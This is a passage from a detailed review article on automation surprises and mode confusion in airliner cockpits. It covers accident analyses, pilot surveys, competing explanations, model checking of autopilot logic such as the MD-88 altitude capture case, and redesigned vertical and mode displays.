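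Some evidence supports this view. Trippe and Mauro identified the trigger for 213 of the surprises they studied. Pilot error triggered 140 of them (66%), while the automation or another aircraft system apparently triggered only 24%. On several of the accident flights, including Bangalore and Ethiopian 302, the crew also failed to take a step that might have saved the aircraft.

But most of the 140 errors had an outside trigger. In 73 cases the pilots were trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control, and in 28 they were dealing with an equipment problem. The remaining 39 errors, or 18% of the 213 surprises, were unprompted. The triggers do not excuse the pilots, who should be able to follow a controller's instruction without error, but they suggest that the number of errors depends on how difficult the automation is to reprogram at short notice. If many competent pilots make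 the same mistake at the same point, as 10 of 12 did in the experiment modelled on Strasbourg, calling it an error does not explain why that point is difficult.

Others think that aircraft have too much automation. In about a quarter of the accidents that the 2013 working group reviewed, the pilots were overconfident in the automated systems. In more than half, investigators found that pilots had become peripheral to controlling the aircraft and were unprepared to take over. More than 60% of the accidents involved a manual flying error. Trainers and pilots told the group that flying skills were fading, partly because some airlines preferred crews to leave the automation on. One of Woods and Sarter's informants said the most important thing to learn about the automation was "when to click it off".

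Lack of practice explains poor recoveries better than it explains surprises. A pilot who is out of practice may stall the aircraft after the autopilot disconnects, but the lack of practice did not cause the disconnection or make it unexpected. The FAA's 1996 team also noted that highly automated airliners had a better safety record than the generation before them. Other improvements contributed, but that record is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation itself makes flying more dangerous.

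Donald Norman argued in 1990 that automation was at an awkward intermediate stage, capable enough to take over much of the pilot's work but not to handle every abnormal situation or keep the crew properly informed. On this view, more automation could help or harm, depending on the feedback that comes with it.

### Coordination and "going sour" accidents

Woods and Sarter developed Norman's argument into an account of pilots and automation as a single team. They reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations because each treats the person and the machine as separate components, one of which must have failed. A mode error, for example, requires both a pilot who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. They also warn against simply shifting blame from the pilot to the designer.

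If feedback is weak, crews should tend to discover surprises from what the aircraft does. Trippe and Mauro's reports support this. In 149 of their 234 cases (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. This proportion may be too high, because pilots are more likely to report such deviations, but it agrees with what Woods and Sarter had seen in simulators.

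When coordination fails badly, the result may be a "going sour" accident, an idea that came from a 1991 study of operating theatre incidents by Cook, Woods and McDonald. Such an accident starts with a small event that looks unimportant, and for a long time the people involved could still recover. Through a series of misunderstandings, omissions and actions that each make sense at the time, they and the automation together turn a manageable situation into a dangerous one. Woods and Sarter suggest that some crashes usually classed as "controlled flight into terrain" are really "managed flight into terrain", because the automation was flying and the crew was supervising it.

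The Turkish Airlines crash at Amsterdam fits the description well. It began with a faulty altimeter that the crew already knew about, and full thrust would still have saved the aircraft when the stall warning began. The grounding of the Royal Majesty, which began with a loose cable, is a slower example. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian accidents, by contrast, the stick shaker was active from takeoff or shortly after, so the trouble never looked minor.

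Woods and Sarter give two reasons why such accidents are rare. Crews are usually skilled enough to stop the sequence, and the sequence requires several unfavourable conditions at once, such as fatigue, weak cooperation between the pilots and an unusual situation they have not trained for.

The escalation principle describes part of the danger. As a situation becomes faster or more abnormal, the crew has to monitor, decide and communicate more. If the automation is awkward to reprogram, reprogramming it adds to this work when the crew has least time. At Bangalore, the pilots spent most of their remaining time trying to correct the mode when they could have pushed the throttles forward. The principle helps explain why knowing the mode did not save them, but not why they chose the slower remedy.

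One of Woods and Sarter's tests for a "going sour" accident is whether people reviewing it afterwards say that all the necessary data were available and wonder why nobody put them together. This is a weakness in the category, because the result depends partly on the reviewers, and hindsight can produce the same reaction to almost any disaster. Their claim that every failure has several contributing causes, none of which is sufficient alone, is also hard to refute. It becomes testable when they turn it into specific predictions, such as that better feedback about future behaviour will help crews detect errors earlier.

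### Literal-minded machines

Another explanation, which starts with the machine, comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 article in Science, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener compared automation to the broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns the boy who gave the order. He argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

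David Woods and Erik Hollnagel took up the idea in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006). They contrast machines, which are literal-minded and cut off from the wider situation, with people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. An autopilot that holds a heading until the fuel runs out is literal-minded because it cannot detect when an order no longer makes sense.

This explains how equipment can meet its specification while doing something no pilot would want, which puzzles both crews and designers. The VNAV descent at 6,000 feet per minute and the nose-up trim at Nagoya were both correct for the active mode.

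Wiener worried most about machines that act too fast for people to stop them. Speed mattered at Dubai, but the Royal Majesty's officers could have taken over the steering at any time if they had known they needed to.

Designers can supply some of the missing context by adding conditions to the logic, but the system applies those conditions literally too. The lockout on the Emirates aircraft's go-around switch was one such condition, and although it was meant to protect the commander, it surprised them. Each new condition also gives pilots another rule to learn, which makes it harder to keep their mental models complete.

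The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), in an argument about AI systems that pursue a badly specified objective very effectively. Autoflight systems, by contrast, pursue simple targets that their designers understand well, and pilots can normally switch the systems off.

Literal-mindedness and poor feedback are compatible explanations. Literal-mindedness explains why the automation departs from what the crew wants, and poor feedback explains why the crew finds out late. If a literal-minded autopilot gave excellent feedback, the crew would still need to correct it, but they could do so in time.

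### Complacency or sensemaking

Researchers also disagree about what happens in the pilot's mind before a surprise. One account emphasises lapses of attention. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published a model that combines complacency, where people check automation too little because they trust it too much, with automation bias, where they rely on its output instead of looking for information themselves. In their model, an operator who sees the automation work well day after day becomes more prone to complacency, shifts attention elsewhere and loses track of the situation. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the habit grows stronger, a process they call "learned carelessness". A single failure may then reduce trust considerably.

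In the other account, the pilot is trying to make sense of events. Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field described it in 2016, drawing on earlier work on sensemaking. A crew has a working story about what is happening, called a frame, which guides where the pilots look and how they interpret what they see. The pilots fit small oddities into the frame or don't notice them, until something contradicts it so clearly that they are surprised and have to find a new one.

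The two accounts explain the Royal Majesty case differently. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy and took it for that buoy. On the first account, he trusted the GPS too much to check properly. On the second, he did check, but he identified the target by assuming the ship was on course. The second account also explains why more checking may not help, since the checks depend on the same mistaken belief.

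De Boer and Dekker used answers from the Dutch survey to compare the models. They derived three pairs of opposing predictions.

| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% rated the fall at 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 6 |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot, once the mismatch became large enough | 89% discovered it themselves |
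| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% lack of knowledge |

The researchers concluded that all three results favoured sensemaking, and that safety efforts should address the complexity of the automation and its surroundings instead of pilots' shortcomings.

### How much the comparison settles

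The answers on trust are the most convincing. If overtrust were the main cause of surprises, a surprise should lower pilots' trust, but for most pilots it did not. However, trust should fall only if the pilot thinks the automation was at fault. A pilot who realises he selected the wrong mode has learned nothing new about the equipment's reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey also wrote only that trust "may" fall considerably.

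The answers about how surprises were discovered are less informative, because the survey asked pilots to recall a time when they had exclaimed "What is it doing now?" Somebody who asks that has usually just noticed something odd, so the wording selects surprises that pilots discovered themselves. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, which were selected differently, air traffic control often noticed first.

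The causes are even harder to interpret. The most common answer by far was a system malfunction, which neither model predicts. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as a lack of understanding. They argue that, because aviation equipment is so reliable, a pilot who reports a malfunction has more likely misunderstood a system that was working correctly.

That is probably true of some of the answers, but it is a large assumption to make about nearly two-thirds of the events. The observers whose data the 2013 working group used recorded a real malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights, whereas a Dutch pilot has a surprise on about 1%. Most of those malfunctions would have been unrelated to the autoflight system. But there are enough of them that real faults could account for many of the surprises, though nobody can tell how many without details of each event.

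The percentages also can't be compared directly, because they have different bases. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots named too much trust or complacency in 38 cases, or 12%. That is a share of the 315 reasons given, since pilots could name several, while the 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. The 38 cases are 21% of the events.

The paper does not state whether the 19% for lack of knowledge is a share of the 315 reasons, as the 12% is, or of events. If the figures for lack of knowledge and wrong inputs were both shares of reasons, the five causes the paper reports would account for about 312 of the 315, leaving only three for the other four causes on the list and "other". The 19% is therefore more likely a share of events. In that case, about 34 pilots named lack of knowledge, slightly fewer than the 38 who named too much trust, and the third result no longer favours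 sensemaking unless the malfunctions count as misunderstandings.

Answers to a separate question about surprises in general give sensemaking modest support. On a scale from 1 (never a factor) to 6 (very often), lack of knowledge averaged 3.1, too much trust 2.9 and lack of situational awareness 2.6. The Brazilian pilots most often cited high workload and lack of mode awareness (41 mentions each), followed by fatigue (31), lack of knowledge (30) and system malfunction (27). But they were asked about mode confusion, which almost by definition involves poor mode awareness, so their answers show how much the ranking depends on the question and do not directly contradict the Dutch results.

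The statistical tests do not distinguish between the models either. They show that the pilots' answers were not spread evenly over the options, which would be true on almost any theory. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that the survey relied on volunteers and self-reports, and that pilots might prefer to remember having spotted the problem themselves. De Boer and other researchers had designed the questionnaire mainly to find out how common surprises were. Dekker had argued since 2004 that terms such as "complacency" blame operators without explaining anything, so he was not neutral about the comparison.

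Pilots also can't easily report their own complacency, because someone who has stopped checking an instrument may not know it. Eye tracking would be better evidence than a questionnaire. The eye-tracking studies found long gaps in attention to the modes, as the complacency model would predict. They also found that some pilots looked at a wrong mode without reacting, which sensemaking explains more naturally, although De Boer and Dekker accept that the complacency model could treat this as a special case of biased attention. The two processes may operate at different moments. Trust and habit could affect how often pilots check, while their current frame affects how they interpret what they see.

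The survey gives reason to doubt that blind trust causes most everyday surprises. It cannot rule out that lapses of attention matter more in the rare surprises that end in accidents, because it included almost none of them.

### Startle and recovery

Surprise occurs when events do not match expectations, whereas startle is a quick physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Either can happen without the other. The officers of the Royal Majesty were surprised but not startled to find Nantucket on the radar, and a loud noise can startle a pilot who was expecting it.

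Many automation surprises build up too slowly to startle anyone. The danger is greater when an unnoticed mismatch ends in a sudden warning, because the crew must then find a new explanation under stress. At Amsterdam, the stick shaker abruptly warned the pilots after the approach had looked normal for more than a minute. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected without any such build-up, and the crew never correctly understood what the aircraft was doing.

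Rankin and her colleagues distinguish two ways a surprise can develop. In one, the pilot quickly adjusts the frame and carries on. One Dutch pilot described an aircraft that turned back towards the start of an approach after he reprogrammed it. The reason was clear, but "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". In the other, a fundamental surprise, the old frame no longer works and no new one is available, so the crew has to question what it believed and search for an explanation. Ngo and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2026 between surprise and confusion in a simulated self-driving car.

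Simulator research suggests that surprise affects how well pilots respond. In 2017 Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall both when they expected it and when they did not. More of them departed from the recommended steps when the stall surprised them, although they had practised the recovery. Landman's 2019 thesis examined startle and surprise, and how training might prepare pilots for them. For *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) asked airline pilots about using a method for managing these reactions on real flights.

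Trippe and Mauro could tell how the crew had responded to an automation surprise in 200 of the reports they studied. The pilots took manual control in 90 of these (45%) and used some form of automation to recover in the other 110. Their response depended on the mode they had been using.

| Automation in use | Cases | Continued with it | Switched to targets set on the control panel | Took manual control |
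|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNAV | 72 | 32% | 22% | 42% |
| LNAV | 36 | 56% | 14% | 22% |
| Control panel targets | 28 | 64% | – | 32% |

Pilots were much less likely to stay with VNAV than with the other two systems. VNAV is the hardest of the three to understand, so they may have been unable to work out quickly what it was doing. VNAV surprises may also have left less time to respond, since a deviation in height can soon bring the aircraft close to other traffic or the ground.

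Trippe and Mauro conclude that pilots do not always need to fly by hand to recover from a surprise. In the reports, pilots often recovered with the automation still on. The reports do not show whether this is safer than flying by hand, because pilots chose their response to suit the situation, and a poor choice that led to a crash would appear in an accident report instead.

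## Finding mode problems by mathematical analysis before use

Pilots usually discover a gap in their understanding of the automation when it surprises them in flight. Engineers can find some of these gaps while the system is still being designed. They write down what the automation does and what a pilot would expect it to do, then search for a sequence of events after which the two differ.

### Comparing two state machines

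A state machine is a simple mathematical description of how something behaves, made up of a set of states, a set of events, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. State machines suit autoflight systems because most autoflight software chooses between modes. According to *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2000), more than 80% of modern flight control code consists of logical statements, and the rest is continuous equations.

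The analyst builds one state machine for the automation and another for the pilot's mental model. The pilot's machine is usually smaller, since nobody needs to know every internal detail to fly the aircraft. Both machines start in matching states and receive the same events, such as a button press or the aircraft nearing an altitude:

s′ = δ(s, e) and q′ = μ(q, e)

Here s is the automation's state, q is the state the pilot has in mind, e is the event, and δ and μ are the rules for the two machines. Take something the pilot cares about, such as whether the aircraft will level off. Let A(s) be what the automation will do and P(q) what the pilot expects. The design avoids this kind of surprise if:

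A(s) = P(q) for every reachable pair (s, q)

A pair is reachable if some sequence of events leads to it from the start. When a reachable pair breaks the condition, the analyst also has the sequence that led to it, which a crew can replay in a simulator.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also compare the mode changes available at each point. They base the pilot's model on the training, manuals and displays, and look for three kinds of fault:

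- **Error state:** the pilot's model is in one mode and the machine is in another.
- **Blocking state:** the machine can make a mode change that is missing from the pilot's model. An A320 pilot who does not know that turning the altitude knob during a capture can activate OPEN DESCENT has this problem.
- **Augmenting state:** the pilot's model includes a mode change that the machine will not make. At Nagoya, the crew apparently expected the LAND button to get them out of go-around mode.

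### The altitude capture incident

In 1995 Everett Palmer of NASA described an incident that became the standard example for this kind of analysis. It happened during a simulator study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in the DC-9 and MD-88. The computer scientist John Rushby retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002).

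The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that holds a set airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. Three seconds later, the autopilot began to capture the selected altitude.

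A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot returned to vertical speed mode, now with no altitude at which to stop. As the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture had in fact armed, but the autopilot disarmed it when the level-off began, because a separate mode, ALT CAP, then took over stopping the climb. Turning the wheel cancelled ALT CAP, and nothing replaced it. The only warning that this could now happen was that the letters ALT disappeared from the armed part of the mode annunciation.

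No display could have stopped the captain from turning the wheel, because nobody can read and react to a label in a tenth of a second. He did have about 12 seconds to notice afterwards, the time it would have taken to cover the remaining 800 feet or so at 4,000 feet per minute.

*Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a short outline of the incident, reports that the pilot wanted a less abrupt level-off. That aim fits a setting of 4,000 feet per minute only if the aircraft was already climbing faster, in which case his attempt to make the level-off gentler prevented it.

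### Working through the example

Rushby's model of the autopilot includes the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. His model of the pilot includes only whether to expect a level-off, and it is based on two plausible beliefs. The first is that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, while the capture determines where it stops. The second is that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it.

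| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot presses the capture button. | The capture arms, or disarms if it was armed. | Switches on or off |
| The pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold. | The pitch mode changes to the one selected. | No change |
| The aircraft nears the selected altitude. | If the capture is armed, the pitch mode becomes ALT CAP and the capture disarms. | No change |
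| The aircraft reaches the selected altitude. | If the pitch mode is ALT CAP or the capture is armed, the pitch mode becomes altitude hold and the capture disarms. | Switches off |

The autopilot will level off if the capture is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP. The condition for avoiding a surprise is therefore:

pilot expects a level-off = (capture armed or pitch mode is ALT CAP)

Three events are enough to break it:

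| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Aircraft will level off | Pilot expects it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| The pilot arms the capture. | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude. | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed. | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

After the second event, the pilot's mental model already differs from how the autopilot works, since the capture has disarmed. This does no harm yet, because the aircraft will still level off. A simplified model causes a surprise only when it leads the pilot to make a wrong prediction about something that matters to them.

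Rushby did the search with Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program from Stanford that tries events in every possible order until the condition fails or no new states remain. Computer scientists call this technique model checking. Murφ found the same three-event path in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

The model leaves out the actual altitudes and speeds. It also allows impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. If the analysis finds no problems, that result still holds, because a model that allows extra behavior includes everything the real system can do. The extra behavior can produce false alarms, which the analyst has to remove by adding detail. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88 in every respect, and meant them only to demonstrate the method.

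### Checking the repair

Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors* (1997) by modelling the autopilot's logic and examining it by hand. They suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft is holding the selected altitude. Turning the wheel during the level-off would then change the rate of climb but not the altitude at which the climb ends.

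Rushby put this change into his model, searched again and found a new mismatch. The repaired autopilot disarmed the capture whenever altitude hold engaged, even if the pilot had selected altitude hold partway through a climb. A pilot climbing to 5,000 feet who paused at 3,000 and then resumed the climb would still expect to stop at 5,000, but the aircraft would keep going. Leveson and Palmer's own specification had the same flaw, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals.

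Rushby changed altitude hold so that it suspended the capture without cancelling it. The next search found another problem. If the pilot pressed the capture button during the level-off, the capture disarmed but the aircraft kept levelling off. He made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and Murφ then found no mismatch in any of the seven reachable states.

This last repair depends on the generous assumption that the pilot knows when the button is inactive. In Rushby's model, a button press that the autopilot ignores does not change the pilot's expectation either. If the pilot thought the press had worked, the mismatch would return. The commander at Dubai made this kind of mistake when he pressed a go-around switch that was inactive after touchdown.

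Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any time. This produced many mismatches. He then added a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the modelled pilot check it before every action. With this change, no action by the pilot led to a mismatch. Real pilots check less reliably, and in the eye-tracking studies they often failed to look at the annunciation after a mode change.

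### Features that invite mode confusion

Analysts can also look for design features that have caused trouble before. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, list six categories that Nancy Leveson and her colleagues had identified. The accidents and incidents in earlier sections provide an example of each:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | On the A320, "33" in the window meant 3,300 feet per minute, and "3.3" meant an angle. |
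| Inconsistent behaviour | Pushing the A320's thrust levers fully forward disconnects the autothrottle below 100 feet but not above. |
| Indirect mode change | The A320 switches from vertical speed to OPEN CLIMB if it gets too slow. |
| Limit on the operator's authority | The 777's go-around switch does nothing after touchdown. |
| Unintended side effect | Selecting a calculation mode on the infusion pump changed the units of the dose. |
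| Lack of feedback | Nothing on the Royal Majesty's main console showed that the GPS receiver had lost its signal. |

Many of these features exist for good reasons. Removing every indirect mode change, for instance, would eliminate the automatic level-off. Designers can therefore use the list to decide where to look more closely, but not what to remove.

Rodriguez and colleagues applied it to the descent logic of a flight management system. They based the example on the MD-11 pilot's guide but invented many of the details, so their findings do not describe the real aircraft. In their version, the computer stops the descent if the aircraft is still faster than a speed limit allows when it is 750 feet above the altitude where the limit begins. The computer resumes the descent once the speed is 3 knots below the limit. The pilot sees a message about the speed appear and later disappear, but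 the mode annunciation stays the same. The researchers suggested announcing when the descent stops and restarts.

The same logic was also inconsistent about when the pilot had to act. When the aircraft was more than 5 knots too fast, the display showed "ADD DRAG" and the pilot had to extend the speed brakes. When it was more than 5 knots too slow, the display showed "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot did not have to act, because the computer would add thrust if the speed fell further. A pilot who used one message as a guide to the other would respond incorrectly.

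### Searching a larger system

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl automated part of this search in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (2003). They used a representative specification of a flight guidance system, the component that chooses modes and calculates pitch and roll commands.

One of the team's questions was how the system could enter roll mode, a default that takes over when another lateral mode disengages. They knew of 19 ways. When they tried to prove mathematically that there were no others, the failed parts of the proof revealed two more. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had missed both.

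The team also examined the flight director button. In some states, whether pressing it turns off the mode annunciations depends on whether the other pilot's flight director is on. A pilot can check that only by looking across at the other pilot's display. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, a difference in behaviour that the system does not indicate to the operator.

They thought this one was probably not a significant source of confusion. But a similar dependence mattered at Bangalore, where switching off one flight director did not restore automatic speed control because the other was still on. The danger of a hidden mode depends on what else the designers connect to it, and an analysis of one component may not include those connections.

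### How rare conditions drop out of pilots' models

The reliability of these comparisons depends on the analyst's account of the pilot's mental model. Leveson's group found from the altitude capture example that they could not identify such errors from the software specification alone, and needed at least a simple model of the operator's view. Analysts cannot observe a mental model directly, so Rodriguez and colleagues took a model from the pilot's guide, while Rushby used one that a pilot might plausibly have.

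Denis Javaux proposed a way to predict where pilots' mental models will differ from the manual. He argued that people unconsciously simplify what they know about a system according to how often they use it. If a condition is nearly always met when a pilot uses a function, the pilot rarely has reason to notice that it matters, and it drops out of the mental model. Pilots may also fill gaps by assuming that a rarely used mode works like a familiar one.

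Suppose a function requires a condition that holds on 199 of every 200 uses. A pilot who uses the function 100 times has a 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of never seeing it fail. Most pilots with that much practice would have seen nothing to contradict the simpler rule that the function always works.

This fits the altitude capture incident. Changing the vertical speed leaves the selected altitude in place for most of a climb, and cancels it only during the short period when the autopilot is levelling off. A pilot could easily learn the rule without the exception. The Dubai accident also fits, because all the normal go-arounds the commander had practised in the simulator began in the air, where the switch works.

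Javaux's theory could also help explain why flight hours made little difference in Mauro and colleagues' survey, because extra hours mostly give pilots more examples of ordinary cases, though the survey did not test this directly. Rushby suggested taking the model in a training manual, removing the conditions that pilots rarely encounter, and checking the result against the real system. This would be less arbitrary than the analyst's guess, but the analyst would still need to estimate how often each condition matters in service.

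### Measuring complexity

Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, tried a method that needs no model of the pilot. They borrowed cyclomatic complexity, a measure that programmers use to count the independent paths through a piece of code. For a diagram with one start and one end, it is:

v = e − n + 2

Here e is the number of arrows and n is the number of points they connect. A mode transition that depends on a single yes-or-no condition scores 2, and one that requires two conditions to be true scores 3. Vakil and Hansman scored the transition from LNAV to a selected heading at 2, and the transition from flight level change to altitude hold at 5.

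Pilots then reported in an online survey which mode changes they found difficult. Those they identified as complex had high scores. This suggests that designers could use the measure to find parts of the logic that need simplifying or better explanation.

However, the score does not identify what will surprise a pilot, and even a system with a low score can cause a surprise. Rushby's version of the altitude capture has only a few rules but can still surprise a pilot. The measure also counts every condition equally, although on Javaux's account the conditions pilots rarely encounter should cause the most trouble.

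### Size and missing detail

The number of states grows quickly as the model becomes more complete. An autoflight system with 25 modes would have 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million, if each mode could be on or off independently. In reality many of these combinations cannot occur, and Rushby notes that model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states. But adding altitude in steps of 100 feet up to 40,000 feet would multiply the total by 400, to more than 13 billion.

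Analysts avoid this by leaving out whatever does not affect the question. Rushby replaced the altitude with two events, nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. This works for a level-off but is harder to apply to a VNAV descent, where the computer's choices depend on continuous calculations of position, height and speed. Such descents were the hardest event for pilots to explain in Mauro and colleagues' survey, so some of the most confusing behaviour is among the hardest to model this way.

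*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation that includes continuous motion. Model checking covers every sequence in a simplified system, while the simulation adds realistic detail but can run only some sequences.

A clean result also does not rule out many of the problems that occur in a cockpit. Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover a pilot who has trouble recalling the right mental model or has too much to attend to. At Bangalore, comparing models could have predicted the unintended mode change, but not the crew's failure to add thrust once they knew about it.

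Many mismatches are harmless, but the tools cannot separate these from the harmful ones. Joshi and colleagues left that judgement to pilots, engineers and human factors specialists. They also found that getting useful information from a failed check often required expert knowledge of the system. An automated search can therefore create a lot of work for the people who review its results.

### From research to practice

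The method has spread beyond autopilots. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews its use for complex systems generally. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for ambiguities that could confuse drivers. They found 23 mode changes for which the specification allowed more than one outcome, all caused by three major ambiguities. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the specification and build systems that behave differently. They also found 52 mode changes that could leave the driver poorly informed about the state of the system.

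Researchers have also used formal models to analyse past accidents, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues did in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. Rushby had proposed a check for pilots changing aircraft, in which the analyst compares the mental model that fits one type with the behaviour of another. Comparing a model of the earlier 737s with the MAX in this way would have shown that pulling back on the column no longer stopped all nose-down trim, provided the analyst had included MCAS in the model of the MAX.

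Leveson's group has since turned to a broader method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. It examines how people, software and organisations can interact to cause a loss, even when no component has failed. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to look for inaccurate mental models and the unsafe actions they lead to. The wider scope helps with problems like those on the Royal Majesty, where two manufacturers made different assumptions about the same data, but the method does not search exhaustively as a model checker does.

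Some manufacturers have used the underlying tools. After the 2003 study, Rockwell Collins applied model checking to software for its commercial flight displays and flight controls, mainly to test whether the software met its written requirements. Miller and colleagues described this work in 2010. Software that meets its requirements can still surprise a pilot, because the requirements may call for behaviour the pilot does not expect.

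## Redesigned displays and controls

Some designers have tried to prevent surprises by showing pilots more of what the automation is doing, and a few have tried to change the automation itself.

### What better feedback would do

Woods and Sarter expected little from small adjustments to the mode annunciation, or from telling pilots to look at it more carefully. They wanted a new kind of display that would meet three requirements:

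1. It draws attention to changes of mode as well as showing the current one.
2. It shows what the automation should do next, and when.
3. It forms a pattern in which pilots can spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate items.

The model for the redesigned displays was the moving map, which draws the programmed route ahead of the aircraft. A pilot who has entered the wrong waypoint may see the route bend in a strange direction long before the aircraft turns. In the Amsterdam accident, by contrast, the label RETARD correctly named the current mode but did not show that the thrust would stay at idle.

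Replacing words with pictures is not enough to meet these requirements. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) describes a set of pictogram annunciations in which the shape of a line shows whether the automation is set to change mode. The first pilots surveyed preferred the pictograms to text, and some said the pictograms made automatic changes more obvious. But these pilots were looking at still pictures, not flying an aircraft.

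### Why one alarm per problem fails

Woods and Sarter warn that adding alarms one at a time gives crews more data but makes it harder to pick out what matters. This can happen when designers respond to an accident by adding an alarm for whatever the crew missed.

If an aircraft had 20 such alarms, and each went off unnecessarily on one flight in 100, pilots would hear a false alarm about once every five flights. The Dutch pilots in the survey described earlier had a surprise on about one flight in 110, so they would hear about 22 false alarms for every surprise. Even if the alarms caught every surprise, crews would have good reason to distrust them.

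An alarm with a fixed threshold also often sounds too early or too late. At Dubai, the low-speed warning came three seconds before impact. A sound that plays whenever the trim moves plays too often, because the trim moves all the time in normal flight. This helps explain why Airbus silenced the A300's trim alarm under autopilot.

Woods and Sarter preferred feedback that builds up gradually and shows when the automation is having difficulty, when it is nearing the limit of its authority, and when it and the pilot are competing for the same control surface. The designer must define what counts as difficulty in each situation and decide how forcefully to interrupt a busy crew. Woods and Sarter saw no way to settle these questions without building prototypes and testing them on crews.

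### Vertical situation displays

Most reported surprises involve altitude or speed, which the moving map shows poorly. Vakil built a display that shows the flight from the side, with distance along the bottom and altitude up the left edge. A green line shows where the aircraft will go if nobody changes anything. Green circles on the line mark planned mode changes, and yellow circles mark changes that the automation will make without a command, such as a reversion at low speed. A bar along the top shows the current mode and the ones expected next.

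Eight airline pilots with glass cockpit experience tested the display in a simulator. They monitored the flight while a researcher flew, and pressed a button to report anything wrong. Each pilot faced seven kinds of problem twice, once with the display and once without it, in different airspace so that they would not recognise the situation. A third of the scenarios contained no problem.

| Problem | Average result with the display | Confidence level |
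|---|---|---|
| A controller asks for a climb too steep for the aircraft, which loses speed. | Reported 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| A controller asks for an urgent descent, and the aircraft goes too fast. | Reported 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| The glide path transmitter fails during an approach. | Reported 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| A tailwind pushes a VNAV descent off its path. | Reported 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
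| A change of vertical speed cancels the altitude capture. | 46 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| The pilot flying selects the wrong altitude. | 117 feet more deviation | Not significant |
| The flaps come down too early, and the aircraft starts to climb. | Reported 0.8 seconds later | Low |

The two largest gains came from helping pilots anticipate what the aircraft would do. Without the display, pilots had to work out in their heads whether the aircraft could keep up the climb or descent. The display showed where the mode would change, and some pilots using it told the controller by how much they would miss the altitude restriction.

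The display made little difference when another instrument already showed the problem. One example was the cancelled altitude capture, the same problem the MD-88 captain faced in the previous section. The green line ran straight through the selected altitude, but the pilots were watching the altimeter, as they had been trained to do.

The gains are probably real. If the display had no effect and the seven tests were independent, the chance of two or more reaching the 95% level would be about 4%. The size of the gains is much less certain, because the study had eight volunteers and they knew they were looking for mode problems. The green line assumed steady conditions, so a change of wind could make it wrong, though it became more accurate as the mode change approached.

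Some airliners, including the Boeing 787, have since adopted vertical displays. Six of Vakil's eight pilots had asked for theirs to show terrain. At Strasbourg, a side view with terrain could have shown the crew that their descent led into a mountain, whichever mode they thought was active.

### A graphical mode manager

Hutchins proposed replacing the control panel as well as adding to the displays. He had noticed that pilots set targets in one place, select modes in another and check the result in a third. He describes a first officer who wanted to slow down at the end of a VNAV descent and pressed the speed button five times. Nothing happened, because the button selects an autothrottle mode that is not available in VNAV. Neither the button nor its label showed this.

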